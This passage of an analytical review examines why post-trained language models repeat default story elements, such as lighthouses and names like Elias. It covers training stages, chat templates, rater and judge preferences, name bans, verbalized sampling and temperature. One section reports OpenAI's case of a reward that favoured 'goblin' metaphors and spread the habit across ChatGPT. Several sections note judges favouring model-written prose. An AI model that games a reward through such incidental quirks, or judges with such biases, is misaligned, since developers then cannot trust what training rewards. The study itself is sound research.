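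Written reasoning could also have narrowed Think's stories. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think checkpoints answer without it. The variety of the final version's stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half of the base model's 0.540. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's parameters and that no task recovered its variety. The story results broadly support this, but the variety of summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. However, a judge preferred the summaries written without reasoning to the reference summary only 12.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those written with it, so much of the regained variety may have come from bad summaries.

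### Random numbers, games and poems

A second comparison, on a different model, also found large losses at SFT. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions. Three come from Tulu, an openly documented training process, and were saved after SFT, after DPO, and after the full process, which adds RL. The fourth is Meta's own Instruct model. They tested each model at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

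In their simplest test, West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's Instruct model gave it most of the time. The base model's answers were spread much more evenly, but 7 was still the most common. They suggest that the preference may begin in the base model and that post-training then strengthens it, as the amplification claim predicts for names like Elias. People also tend to choose 7 when asked for a random number, so the base model may have learned the preference from human writing.

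When the post-trained models had to give ten numbers in one answer, they rarely used a number twice. Random sequences most often contained three repeats, as did the base model's. A model can thus avoid repeating itself when its earlier choices are in the context, even if it keeps giving the same number across separate conversations.

West and Potts also tested the models with a game of hide-and-seek. The model picks a hiding place, and a program that knows the model's probabilities searches the most likely one, so a predictable model loses. The 70-billion-parameter base model's win rate was 51 percentage points higher than its loss rate. This margin fell to 6.2 after Tulu's SFT, −30.2 after DPO, and −33.6 after the full process. The 8-billion-parameter models followed the same pattern. SFT reduced unpredictability the most, DPO also reduced it substantially, and the last stage had little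 further effect.

The results for poetry are less detailed. In a small contest with human judges, the base models wrote the most original poems in every case, while the post-trained models' poems seemed more pleasant but less original. But originality is judged one poem at a time, so a model could write an original poem and then write nearly the same one for the next user.

### The effect of the chat template

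Comparisons between training stages usually change more than the model's parameters. Chat products wrap each request in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Normally only post-trained models receive these markers. West and Potts, for example, gave each model the format it was designed for, so some of the difference between a base model and its post-trained versions could come from the template.

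In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by keeping each model's parameters fixed. They gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without the template, and measured variety as the embedding distance between answers. On prompts from the WritingPrompts forum, every model's answers were 18% to 37% more varied without the template. On completions of short everyday stories, removing the template roughly doubled variety for three of the five models. Across nine tasks and five models, the template reduced variety in 41 of 45 comparisons.

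The effect was clearest with an open request for a random news item. Without the template, the 1,024 headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects, but with it they were overwhelmingly about science. Yun and colleagues then removed the template in steps. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", increased variety only a little, and using the instruction alone produced the most variety.

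These story figures don't separate good continuations from bad ones. A model trained on millions of examples with the markers may write less coherently without them, which would also raise the distances. The headlines are more convincing evidence, because a sports headline is a good answer to a request for random news.

The template also has an effect only because SFT and later stages have paired its marker tokens with a certain kind of answer. Yun and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to the markers turns them into a cue for such answers. Removing the template therefore avoids part of what training has taught the model but doesn't undo it. The template's effect is probably too small to explain Olmo's results by itself. Adding the template reduced story variety by 15% to 27% in the five models, while Think's SFT reduced Olmo's by 56%. This comparison is only rough because the two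 studies used different embedding models and sampling settings.

### Models that are too varied

All of these comparisons treat the base model as the standard, but a model that has become less varied than its base model isn't necessarily less varied than people are. Some of the chat models that Skobelev and colleagues tested on programming problems, for instance, started out more varied than the human solutions. To show how that can happen, they split the average difference between the model's collision probability and the human one into three parts:

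difference = variance + Σb² + 2Σpb

Here p is the human probability of an answer, and b is the model's average probability minus p. The variance reflects differences between repeated training runs. The variance and Σb² can't be negative, so they can only add repetition. The last part can be negative and can outweigh the other two.

Suppose that human writers choose three names 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while a model gives each name a probability of one third in every run. Two of the model's answers match 33% of the time, compared with 46% for the human writers, so the model repeats names less often even though its probabilities differ from the human shares. If p is the human share for each name and b is the model's probability minus p, then Σb² is 0.127 and 2Σpb is −0.253. The variance across runs is zero, so these two terms add up to the difference between the match rates, about −0.127.

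When SFT makes a model's stories less varied, the cause may be that the SFT examples vary little, or that the base model's stories were too varied to begin with. These comparisons don't show that any model's stories are too varied.

Stories from the WritingPrompts forum could show how much of the loss is excessive, because several people often answer the same prompt. If 16 human stories for one prompt had an average distance of 0.50, Olmo's base model would be close to the human level, and nearly all of the loss at SFT would be excessive. If the average were 0.25, the SFT stages would have brought Olmo roughly to the human level, and the excess would come from DPO and RL.

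### Separating the data from the method

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can show when a model's stories changed, but a new stage usually brings both new data and a new training objective. Think's SFT, for example, introduced example answers from two other models and the habit of answering requests, and either could have narrowed the stories. The effect of a stage also depends on the model it starts from. DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in Instruct and 4% in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to each model's state before DPO, since Think had already lost so much variety that there was little left to remove.

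One could separate the effects of DPO's data from those of its objective by training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with ordinary DPO and the other with SFT on only the accepted answers. If both copies' stories narrowed equally, the accepted answers would be enough to explain the loss of variety, but if only the DPO copy narrowed, the contrast with the rejected answers would be responsible. Ettinger and colleagues' test on an early version of Olmo had this design but measured benchmark scores. Sending "write a story" to each copy a thousand times and counting the lighthouses and characters named Elara would extend the test to creative writing.

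## What raters, reward models and automatic judges prefer in writing

Apart from chance in sampling, DPO and RL can make lighthouse stories more common only if the scoring favours lighthouses or something that tends to appear with them. The scores come from people, reward models trained to predict people's choices, and language models used as judges. Researchers have measured what these scorers prefer in scientific abstracts, poems, short stories and chat answers. None of the experiments compares a story set at a lighthouse with the same story set elsewhere, so they provide only indirect evidence about the default story elements.

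### A slight preference for overused words

For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. Participants read pairs of scientific abstracts and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Both abstracts described the same research in about 105 words, but one contained far more of the words that Meta's Llama uses more often after post-training.

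To build the pairs, Juzek and Ward had Llama write 500 abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords. Each word's score was the percentage increase in its frequency from the base to the post-trained model, divided by 1,000, and an abstract's score was the sum of its words' scores. They discarded abstracts with words such as "realm" that participants might have recognised as a sign of AI writing. They kept 30 pairs of abstracts with similar lengths and wide gaps in score. The higher-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7.

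Participants chose the higher-scoring abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats the ratings as independent, even though the 213 people left after exclusions gave about 19 each. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 55%. The paper reports an overwhelming result for this analysis too, but only because it compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%, the share expected if participants had no preference.

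The word "nuanced" makes the result harder to interpret. It had the largest increase of any word, more than 8,000%, so a single use adds 8.3 to an abstract's score. Yet when the higher-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. They noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test. If it holds up, raters' liking for a word can't fully explain its rise, because these raters slightly disliked the word that rose most.

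A preference of 52.4% would still matter if it were real. A reward model that learned it exactly would score the favoured abstract about 0.1 higher. With the KL penalty weight of 0.1 used in earlier examples, training to the optimum would multiply that abstract's odds by 2.6. This is the combined effect of many words, and the effect of any one would usually be much smaller.

Juzek and Ward suggest that raters might prefer such words partly because raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. Raters who skim an unfamiliar text may also treat certain words as a sign of quality. The same could happen with fiction, where a lighthouse or an old clockmaker might make a text seem like a proper story to a hurried rater, but nobody has tested this.

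### Ordinary readers and published stories

Psychologists at Villanova University gave 2,587 adults six short stories to read. Professional authors had written three for prestigious literary magazines, and the other three were ChatGPT's versions of the same stories. Readers rated ChatGPT's versions as better and felt more absorbed in them, according to a Ukrainian news report, Інше ТВ's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026). A German radio report, Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber*, adds that nearly all participants rated the ChatGPT stories higher. Neither report gives the size of the difference.

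The psychologists' explanation is that ChatGPT's stories are more direct, easier to follow and clearer about their themes. Russell and colleagues likewise found that narrators explain the theme more often in models' stories than in human ones. If the raters who judge stories during training share this preference for clear themes, their scores would make stated themes more common. The scores would not favour any particular name or setting, since a story can have a clear theme with any of them.

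The experiment compared ChatGPT's stories with human ones, while raters in training usually compare one model's answer with another's. ChatGPT had also been through post-training, so readers may like its stories because earlier raters liked the same qualities, or those qualities may have come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

Professional editors and writers may judge the stories differently. The human stories were written for prestigious magazines, whose editors presumably chose them over many others, but no editor or professional writer rated ChatGPT's versions. In one part of the experiment, participants identified the author correctly only 39.93% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Participants with a lot of literary experience were no better than others at telling which stories ChatGPT had written, but this is a different skill from judging whether a story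 is good.

*Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites several less favourable studies, which found models' stories lacking in originality, rhetorical complexity or nuanced characters. An editor who reads hundreds of submissions would also notice that lighthouses keep recurring, but a participant who reads six stories, or a rater who compares two, has little chance to tire of them.

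Readers also respond to what they believe about the author. Deena Weisberg, the senior researcher on the Villanova study, said participants gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT stories they had been told a person wrote. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) examines whether such labels also sway model judges, and focuses on literary style because it has no objectively correct answer. This effect should matter little in training, where raters usually know that both answers come from a model.

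### How closely reward models match people

A reward model learns from people's choices but reproduces them imperfectly. Jiang and colleagues measured this mismatch for open requests, most of which ask for some kind of creative writing. They took 50 requests with 10 pairs of answers each and had 25 people choose the better answer in each pair, whereas ordinary preference data often have about three judgements per pair. This gave 12,500 judgements. They also collected 18,750 ratings of single answers, with 25 people rating each answer.

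They then scored the same answers with six highly ranked reward models and compared the results using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the pairs in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The best reward model, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its Tulu models, reached 0.40. The other five were between 0.05 and 0.25. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score overall quality, its scores reached 0.24.

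These correlations are low overall, and lower still for pairs on which people disagreed. Among the 65% of pairs with the most disagreement, the Tulu reward model's correlation fell to 0.17. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and judges are poorly calibrated where tastes differ, and suggest that this is because developers train them mostly on examples with clear winners.

That explanation may be right, but the correlation could drop this much without it. Suppose the share of people who prefer the first answer has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across all pairs, and a reward model's scores correlate at 0.40 with the votes of 25 raters. Keeping only the two thirds of pairs with the most even votes reduces the standard deviation to about 13 points. Even if the reward model's errors were no larger than before, its correlation would fall to about 0.19, simply because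 there is less real difference to detect. The drop from 0.40 to 0.17 is therefore weak evidence that reward models have a special problem with disputed answers.

For default story elements, it matters more how reward models score answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models score such answers differently, which leads training to overvalue one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about weak KL penalties depends on such differences. But a correlation doesn't show how large the differences are. A reward model could rank two equally popular stories in a meaningless order but score them only 0.001 apart, and training would barely distinguish them.

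Jiang and colleagues also scored the answers with 56 ordinary language models, using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. These scores had correlations of 0.31 to 0.46 with people's choices. All 56 models did better than five of the six reward models, which developers build specifically to predict what people prefer.

This could be evidence about typicality bias, but the main text doesn't specify whether a high score means a predictable answer or an unpredictable one. If it means a predictable one, people chose the more predictable answer fairly often, as the typicality account requires. The opposite reading would contradict that account. Length would complicate either reading, because longer answers usually have lower perplexity per token, and people may prefer them for their detail.

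### Judges that read models' stories

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people and can follow written criteria. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model judge with human raters on stories by people and by language models, with authorship hidden from both. The judge's ratings differed significantly from the human ratings on all 11 aspects of creativity tested.

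The judge strongly favoured the model-written stories, giving all of them perfect marks on several aspects, including originality, value and overall creativity. The paper calls this a self-preference bias, but the stories came from several different models, so the judge seems to have favoured model-written prose in general, not just its own.

This preference for model-written stories would matter much more if developers used the judge to select examples for SFT than if they used it in RL. In RL, the candidates all come from the model in training. If eight stories receive the same perfect mark, none is above the group's average, so the scores don't make any of them more likely. An SFT filter that kept only the stories with perfect marks would keep the models' lighthouse stories and drop many of the human ones. Training on the remaining stories would help pass on older models' habits, even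 though the judge doesn't specifically reward lighthouses.

Not every model favours its own work. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), six models wrote poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, and each judged the poems of all six. Baichuan, GLM and Mistral rated their own poems higher than the other models did, while DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen rated theirs lower. This even split is consistent with models having no general tendency to favour themselves.

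The comparison also does not separate favouritism from leniency. Suppose Mistral gave every poem 4.5 and the other judges gave every poem 4.0. Mistral would rate its own poems 0.5 higher than the other judges did, even though it gave all six writers the same score. A test for favouritism would check whether Mistral rated its own poems further above the other writers' poems than the other judges did. The 36 combinations contain the data for this check.

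How well automatic judges agree with people depends on which quality they judge and on whether a person or a model wrote the text. *CLIN* (2026) compared seven model judges with human raters on short Persian literary texts. The judges' agreement with people on the more structured qualities, adapted from a standard creativity test, was similar for human and model-written texts. Their agreement on overall creativity and emotion varied more between the two kinds of text. These broad impressions are probably closer to what a rater has in mind when asked which of two stories is better.

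Comparisons were not consistently more reliable than marks out of 10. When the same researchers gave the judges a reference text to compare with, the results changed considerably with the choice of reference, and no single reference improved agreement in every case. The choice of comparison can matter in preference data too. A lighthouse story might be preferred to a dull story but not to a lively one, so the developer's choice of pairs can affect what the model learns.

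### Ornate nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's models could tell literary prose from an imitation of it. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, then asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void".

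According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated such nonsense higher, even when they reasoned before answering. Heilig repeated the tests many times, but the work had not yet been peer-reviewed. The report gives no average scores, so it is unclear whether ratings rose slightly, such as from 6 to 7, or sharply, such as from 2 to 9.

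Heilig also noticed that GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment" after he published a similar test in August 2025. He suspects that someone at OpenAI changed the chatbot to recognise them. If so, results on the published phrases would understate the problem, and a fair replication would need new ones. But the model might instead have learned about the experiment from web pages about it.

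Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who wasn't involved in the research, told AFP that people might not be so different. Heilig's experiment can't settle that without human ratings of the same sentences. People could plausibly rate obscure prose highly if they assumed it was literature and blamed themselves for not understanding it.

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, took good passages and weakened one feature at a time, such as the vocabulary, rhythm, voice or sentence structure. Two reasoning models then rated the results. Changes to structure and voice affected the ratings much more than changes to vocabulary alone.

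That seems to conflict with Heilig's results, but the tests changed different things. Replacing the words in a well-built passage with duller ones keeps its structure and voice. Heilig's extreme versions abandon the plain narration as well as the plain words, so the models may have been responding to the tone and the broken syntax. Researchers could separate the effect of the words from that of tone and syntax by putting Heilig's strange words into his original plain sentences, and by writing nonsense that uses only ordinary words.

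Moëll also found that the models' stated reasons did not always match how their ratings changed. A judge might attribute a high mark to a story's originality when the story's tone had raised it. Developers who rely on these explanations to learn what they are rewarding could therefore be misled.

A preference for atmospheric prose could help explain the style of default stories. Gemini's story about a keeper who tends a ball of captured nebula reads more like Heilig's inflated sentences than the example of the man in the rain. A judge with this preference might give all such stories higher scores, and the name Elias would become more common if it often appeared in them. But the preference alone doesn't explain why the setting is a lighthouse, since an observatory, a monastery or a multi-storey car park could be described in the same style.

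### Choosing elements for a story

Jung and colleagues tried to measure models' preferences without using finished prose. They wrote 200 short story specifications, 50 each for events, style, characters and setting. Six commercial models, including Claude, Gemini and three versions of GPT, chose from the list and justified their choices. In the main version of the test, the models received all 200 specifications in random order, without category labels, and picked 20. The main results come from 2,880 runs of this version, out of 8,820 in the whole study.

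The models chose style specifications 1.78 times as often as event specifications, setting specifications 1.28 times as often, and character specifications 0.98 times as often. A typical selection of 20 would therefore include about seven for style, five for setting, and four each for events and characters, compared with five of each in an even split. The difference is consistent but not enormous. Of the six models, GPT-4.1 favoured style the most.

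When Jung and colleagues asked for unconventional choices, the models picked 36% more specifications for setting, 19% fewer for events and 29% fewer for characters than under the basic instruction. The share for style barely changed. This shift may explain why asking for a more creative story can produce a stranger setting with much the same events, but the experiment did not test that, since it involved no stories.

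Jung and colleagues interpret the choices as a latent preference for style, but style specifications may simply be easier to combine. The models had to choose 20 specifications for one story and explain how they fitted together. Two plots can easily contradict each other, while a melancholy tone, a first-person narrator and long sentences are usually compatible. A person given the same task might also choose extra style specifications to avoid conflicts, but the study included no human writers for comparison.

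The format of the question also affected the results. When the models chose five specifications for each of the four elements together, instead of one element at a time, the adjusted share of one category fell by 21 percentage points. Preferences that change this much with the format are unlikely to transfer unchanged to a judge's scores, let alone to a model's own stories. Jung and colleagues limit their claims to what the models select.

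These choices and Moëll's ratings both suggest that judges give more weight to style than to events. If so, repeating plots would lower a model's scores only a little. Two stories in which a keeper finds an old letter could receive very different scores because of their prose, while an unusual plot would not raise a story's score. This would help explain why the defaults persist through training, but not where they came from.

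### The reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's April 2026 account of ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" is the clearest published case of a scorer that favoured particular words. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become too familiar. OpenAI began to check the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute numbers, so the words may still have been rare, and the company did not find the rise alarming at the time.

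The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. The personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. The instructions could account for some of that, since a model asked to be playful will probably use more fanciful comparisons, but OpenAI says they only partly explain the quirkiness.

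To look for the rest of the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written during RL. For each task, it compared the scores of answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with the scores of those that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

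OpenAI doesn't publish the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets consistent with the percentage is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16. If the reward had been equally likely to go either way in each dataset, it would have favoured the creatures in 16 or more of the 21 only about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, chance would be a less likely explanation, although related datasets would provide less evidence than independent ones.

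Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same task shows a scorer's preferences better than counting words in training text does. Answers to a question about a fantasy game will mention goblins whether or not goblins raise the score, but the mentions will appear in both high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Comparing the two groups therefore removes the effect of the subject.

The word "goblin" itself may not have earned the extra score. Answers with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness. OpenAI describes both possibilities. It says the reward gave particularly high scores to metaphors with creatures, but it also describes the feedback loop as starting with a reward for playful style in general. One test would be to replace "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and score them again. If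 the scores stayed the same, the word was merely common in answers that scored well for other reasons.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins more often without them, by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, if the rate had risen from 1% to 5% with the instructions, it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1% without them.

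If training raised the word's score inside the network by a similar amount with and without the instructions, we would expect the word's frequency to grow by a similar factor in both cases. This is because adding a fixed amount to a rare word's log-odds multiplies its probability by a fixed factor. The same parameters produce the answers with and without the instructions, so an adjustment made in one situation can easily carry over to the other. OpenAI's published evidence fits this explanation but does not show which parameters changed.

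OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can spread a habit further, in five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for SFT.
5. The model that learns from these examples uses the word more readily.

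Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain the word and the reward raises that to 3%. If developers train the next model on a fair sample of those answers during SFT, it could start at about 3%, and the same reward would raise that to around 9%. The rate would grow faster if developers kept only the highest-scoring answers, because a larger share of those would contain the word.

There is less evidence for the later steps than for the reward. OpenAI doesn't say how many mentions of goblins and gremlins it found in GPT-5.5's SFT data, or how that data compares with earlier data. Its search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as habitual words, but most uses of "frog" were justified. GPT-5.5 could have learned to mention goblins from this data, but the finding doesn't show how often it would have mentioned them without those examples.

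In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which had produced two thirds of the goblin mentions, and GPT-5.4's reasoning version then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI never offered the personality to users in GPT-5.5, but that model still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy instructions can't have been the immediate cause of those mentions, so the habit must have been in GPT-5.5's parameters.

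It is unclear how the goblin habit got into GPT-5.5. OpenAI started training the model before it discovered the cause of the habit, and it doesn't say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. The reward could have created the habit again if it was still in use; otherwise, the examples written by earlier models are the more likely source. OpenAI then removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so if a later model doesn't mention goblins, outsiders won't know which change was responsible.

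OpenAI added an instruction to Codex for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction can suppress a habit, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

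The Decoder states as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit to ChatGPT's other modes. OpenAI is slightly more cautious and writes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. To run a controlled test, researchers would train two copies of one model that differ only in this reward, then train further models on each copy's answers, with and without the creature words. OpenAI has published no such test, and outsiders can't run one because the data, the reward and the earlier versions of the model are private.

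The goblin case is still the best evidence that a reward can turn an incidental word into a widespread habit, but applying it to fiction takes some care. Removing a goblin metaphor leaves the rest of an answer intact, whereas a lighthouse determines who a story's characters are, what they do all night and often how the story ends. Applied to answers to "write a story", OpenAI's comparison could show that a reward model prefers stories with lighthouses, but it would reveal much less about why, because those stories would differ from others in so many ways.

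## Tests that change the prompt, the sampling or the training

Changing the prompt, the sampling or the training can test the proposed causes of the lighthouse stories. A different request or a higher temperature might bring back alternatives to the lighthouse if post-training only made them unlikely, but no prompt could if post-training had erased them. If the SFT examples set a model's defaults, changing those examples should change the stories even without any scoring.

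### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling tests whether the alternatives a model learned in pretraining survive post-training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that typicality bias leads a model to answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but the most typical list of five contains five different jokes. If the request also asks for probabilities, they expect the answer to approximate the range of jokes the model learned in pretraining and so recover much of the base model's variety.

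They collected 30 answers to each prompt from models by several companies. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage.

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a poem | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Continuing a story | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Writing a joke | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report that their method makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. But asking for a plain list accounts for 59% of the improvement on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes. A model that writes five stories in one answer has the first four in its context when it starts the fifth, so it can avoid repeating them. West and Potts saw the same effect when they asked models for ten random numbers in one answer.

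Adding probabilities to the list made a larger difference in human ratings, at least for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), readers rated pairs of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, the plain list again produced nearly all the gain.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities on a set of simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers per question, the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 68.6% of the possible answers, and the matching prompt without probabilities covered 68.1%. Another prompt without probabilities covered 89.8%, so the format of the request mattered far more than the probabilities.

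These results show that a model can still produce many alternatives after post-training, but not that the prompt gives access to the base model's probabilities. The percentages in the answer are text the model writes, and may differ from the probabilities it uses to choose tokens. The 66.8% figure also compares only the amount of variety, and two models can write equally varied stories about quite different things.

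Zhang and colleagues found that the prompt also increased variety in a model that had been through SFT but had not yet been trained on raters' choices. Something other than those choices must have narrowed that model's answers, so the prompt's success isn't specific evidence for typicality bias either.

The recovery is also incomplete. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked post-trained Qwen and Llama models for several stories in one answer and told them to make the stories different. The stories became more varied, but remained less varied than the base models'. Both kinds of list also lowered the quality of the writing, according to the model judge that Zhang and colleagues used, though less so in larger models. Having the model reason before it wrote the list avoided most of this loss.

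### Banning names and drafting new ones

Banning the name Elias should leave a reasonable spread of other names if the model overuses only that one. If the whole distribution is lopsided, the ban should make the next most likely names more common. With the earlier invented probabilities of 60% for Elias, 30% for Mara and 10% for Dolores, banning Elias would raise Mara to 75%, and the chance that two stories share a name would rise from 46% to 62.5%.

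*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested bans and several other remedies on 20 models. The study collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Most requests constrained the story by specifying five things it had to include in a fixed order, shown as pictures or listed as words.

Their main measure is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name:

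collision probability = Σ c(c − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

Here c is the number of characters with a given name, N is the number of all named characters, and the sum covers every name. Suppose that, of ten characters, four are called Elias, three are called Mara and three have unique names. The collision probability is (4 × 3 + 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9), or 20%. If a ban on Elias and Mara leads to five characters called Hemlock and five with unique names, the probability rises to 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%. Counting only Elias and Mara would make the ban look completely successful, although repetition has slightly increased.

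Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore separate collisions on old favourites from collisions on all other names. Old favourites are names that made up at least 2% of a model's characters without any remedy. The last column of the table shows how many of the English names appear in a register of real American names.

| Method | Collisions on old favourites | Collisions on other names | Real names in English stories |
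|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 7.0% | 0.2% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 favourite names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Second model reviews the names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Drafting sets and rejecting repeated names | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban produced new favourite names. Google's Gemma 3 had used Tiber 68 times in about 200 stories, and after the ban it used Hemlock 44 times and Fitzwilliam 36 times. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters, but the ban led it to use Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues write that the new names concentrate "just as heavily" as the old ones. That is true of some models but not on average, since the ban cut total collisions from about 7.2% to 1.6%. The ban also pushed the models towards invented names, such as Zorvath. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no clear effect.

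In their most effective method, the model first writes the story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability. A program rejects any set containing a name given to 2% or more of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, then uses the remaining set that the model rated most probable. This reduced the average collision probability from 7.3% to 0.4% but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens.

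In one intermediate version, the model used placeholders and chose names once afterwards, which lowered collisions by 4.3 percentage points. In another, it proposed five sets of names and none were rejected, which lowered collisions by 6.2 points. Adding rejection brought the total to 6.7 points, so most of the improvement came from changing how the model chose names rather than from blocking its favourite names.

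But the list request also produced default names. Verbalized sampling had weakened one Qwen model's preference for Elara without removing it. Without rejection, Elara remained the model's most common name throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of the characters.

The 0.4% figure is partly a result of how names were counted. The method produced many more full names, and the main measure counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted only first names, the figure was 1.0%, about the same as for the reviewing model. Three readers, one of them a co-author, compared a small number of stories without knowing which method had produced them, and showed no significant preference between the new names and the ordinary ones.

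Written reasoning didn't reduce name collisions, as it should have if models used the same names because they chose them hastily. In the four model families that allowed a comparison, collisions were 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points higher with reasoning. Showing the five required items as pictures instead of words made a much larger difference in some models. In Qwen 3.5 9B, it cut collisions from 13.5% to 1.4%, although neither request mentioned names. A model's preference for a name evidently depends on context that has no obvious connection with naming.

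Changing the names in a story does little to change its plot. For example, the keeper can be renamed Kaelen and still climb 212 steps every night. In a smaller test without the five required items, the stories were more alike, with an average embedding similarity of 0.312 instead of 0.271. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names barely changed this figure, which was then 0.309. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not try their best method on prompts without the required items.

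### Raising the temperature

Changing the sampling temperature can test for typicality bias. Suppose post-training raised the probabilities of equally good answers to a power. For a one-token name, sampling at a temperature equal to that power would exactly undo the change. Raising the temperature should then bring back good alternatives without filling the text with errors.

Raising the temperature often increases errors faster than good alternatives. Suppose the next token decides a story's setting. At a temperature of 1, the model gives "lighthouse" 98.5% and "bakery" 1%, and the remaining 0.5% is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens that make no sense there. At a temperature of 1.5, "lighthouse" falls to 47%, but "bakery" rises only to 2.2%. The nonsense tokens together rise to 51%, though each is still very unlikely.

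A smaller increase in temperature keeps the text readable but mostly affects choices between words that were already close in probability, such as whether the keeper is "old" or "weathered". At a temperature of 1.1, the lighthouse in the same example would still have a probability of about 96%. So the wording can vary from story to story while the setting and plot stay the same.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested possible next tokens in 14 models. They had the model complete the text after each token, then asked a judge whether the result was acceptable. In these models, good tokens turned up far down the ranking, mixed with bad ones. A rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must therefore either discard many good ones or keep some bad ones.

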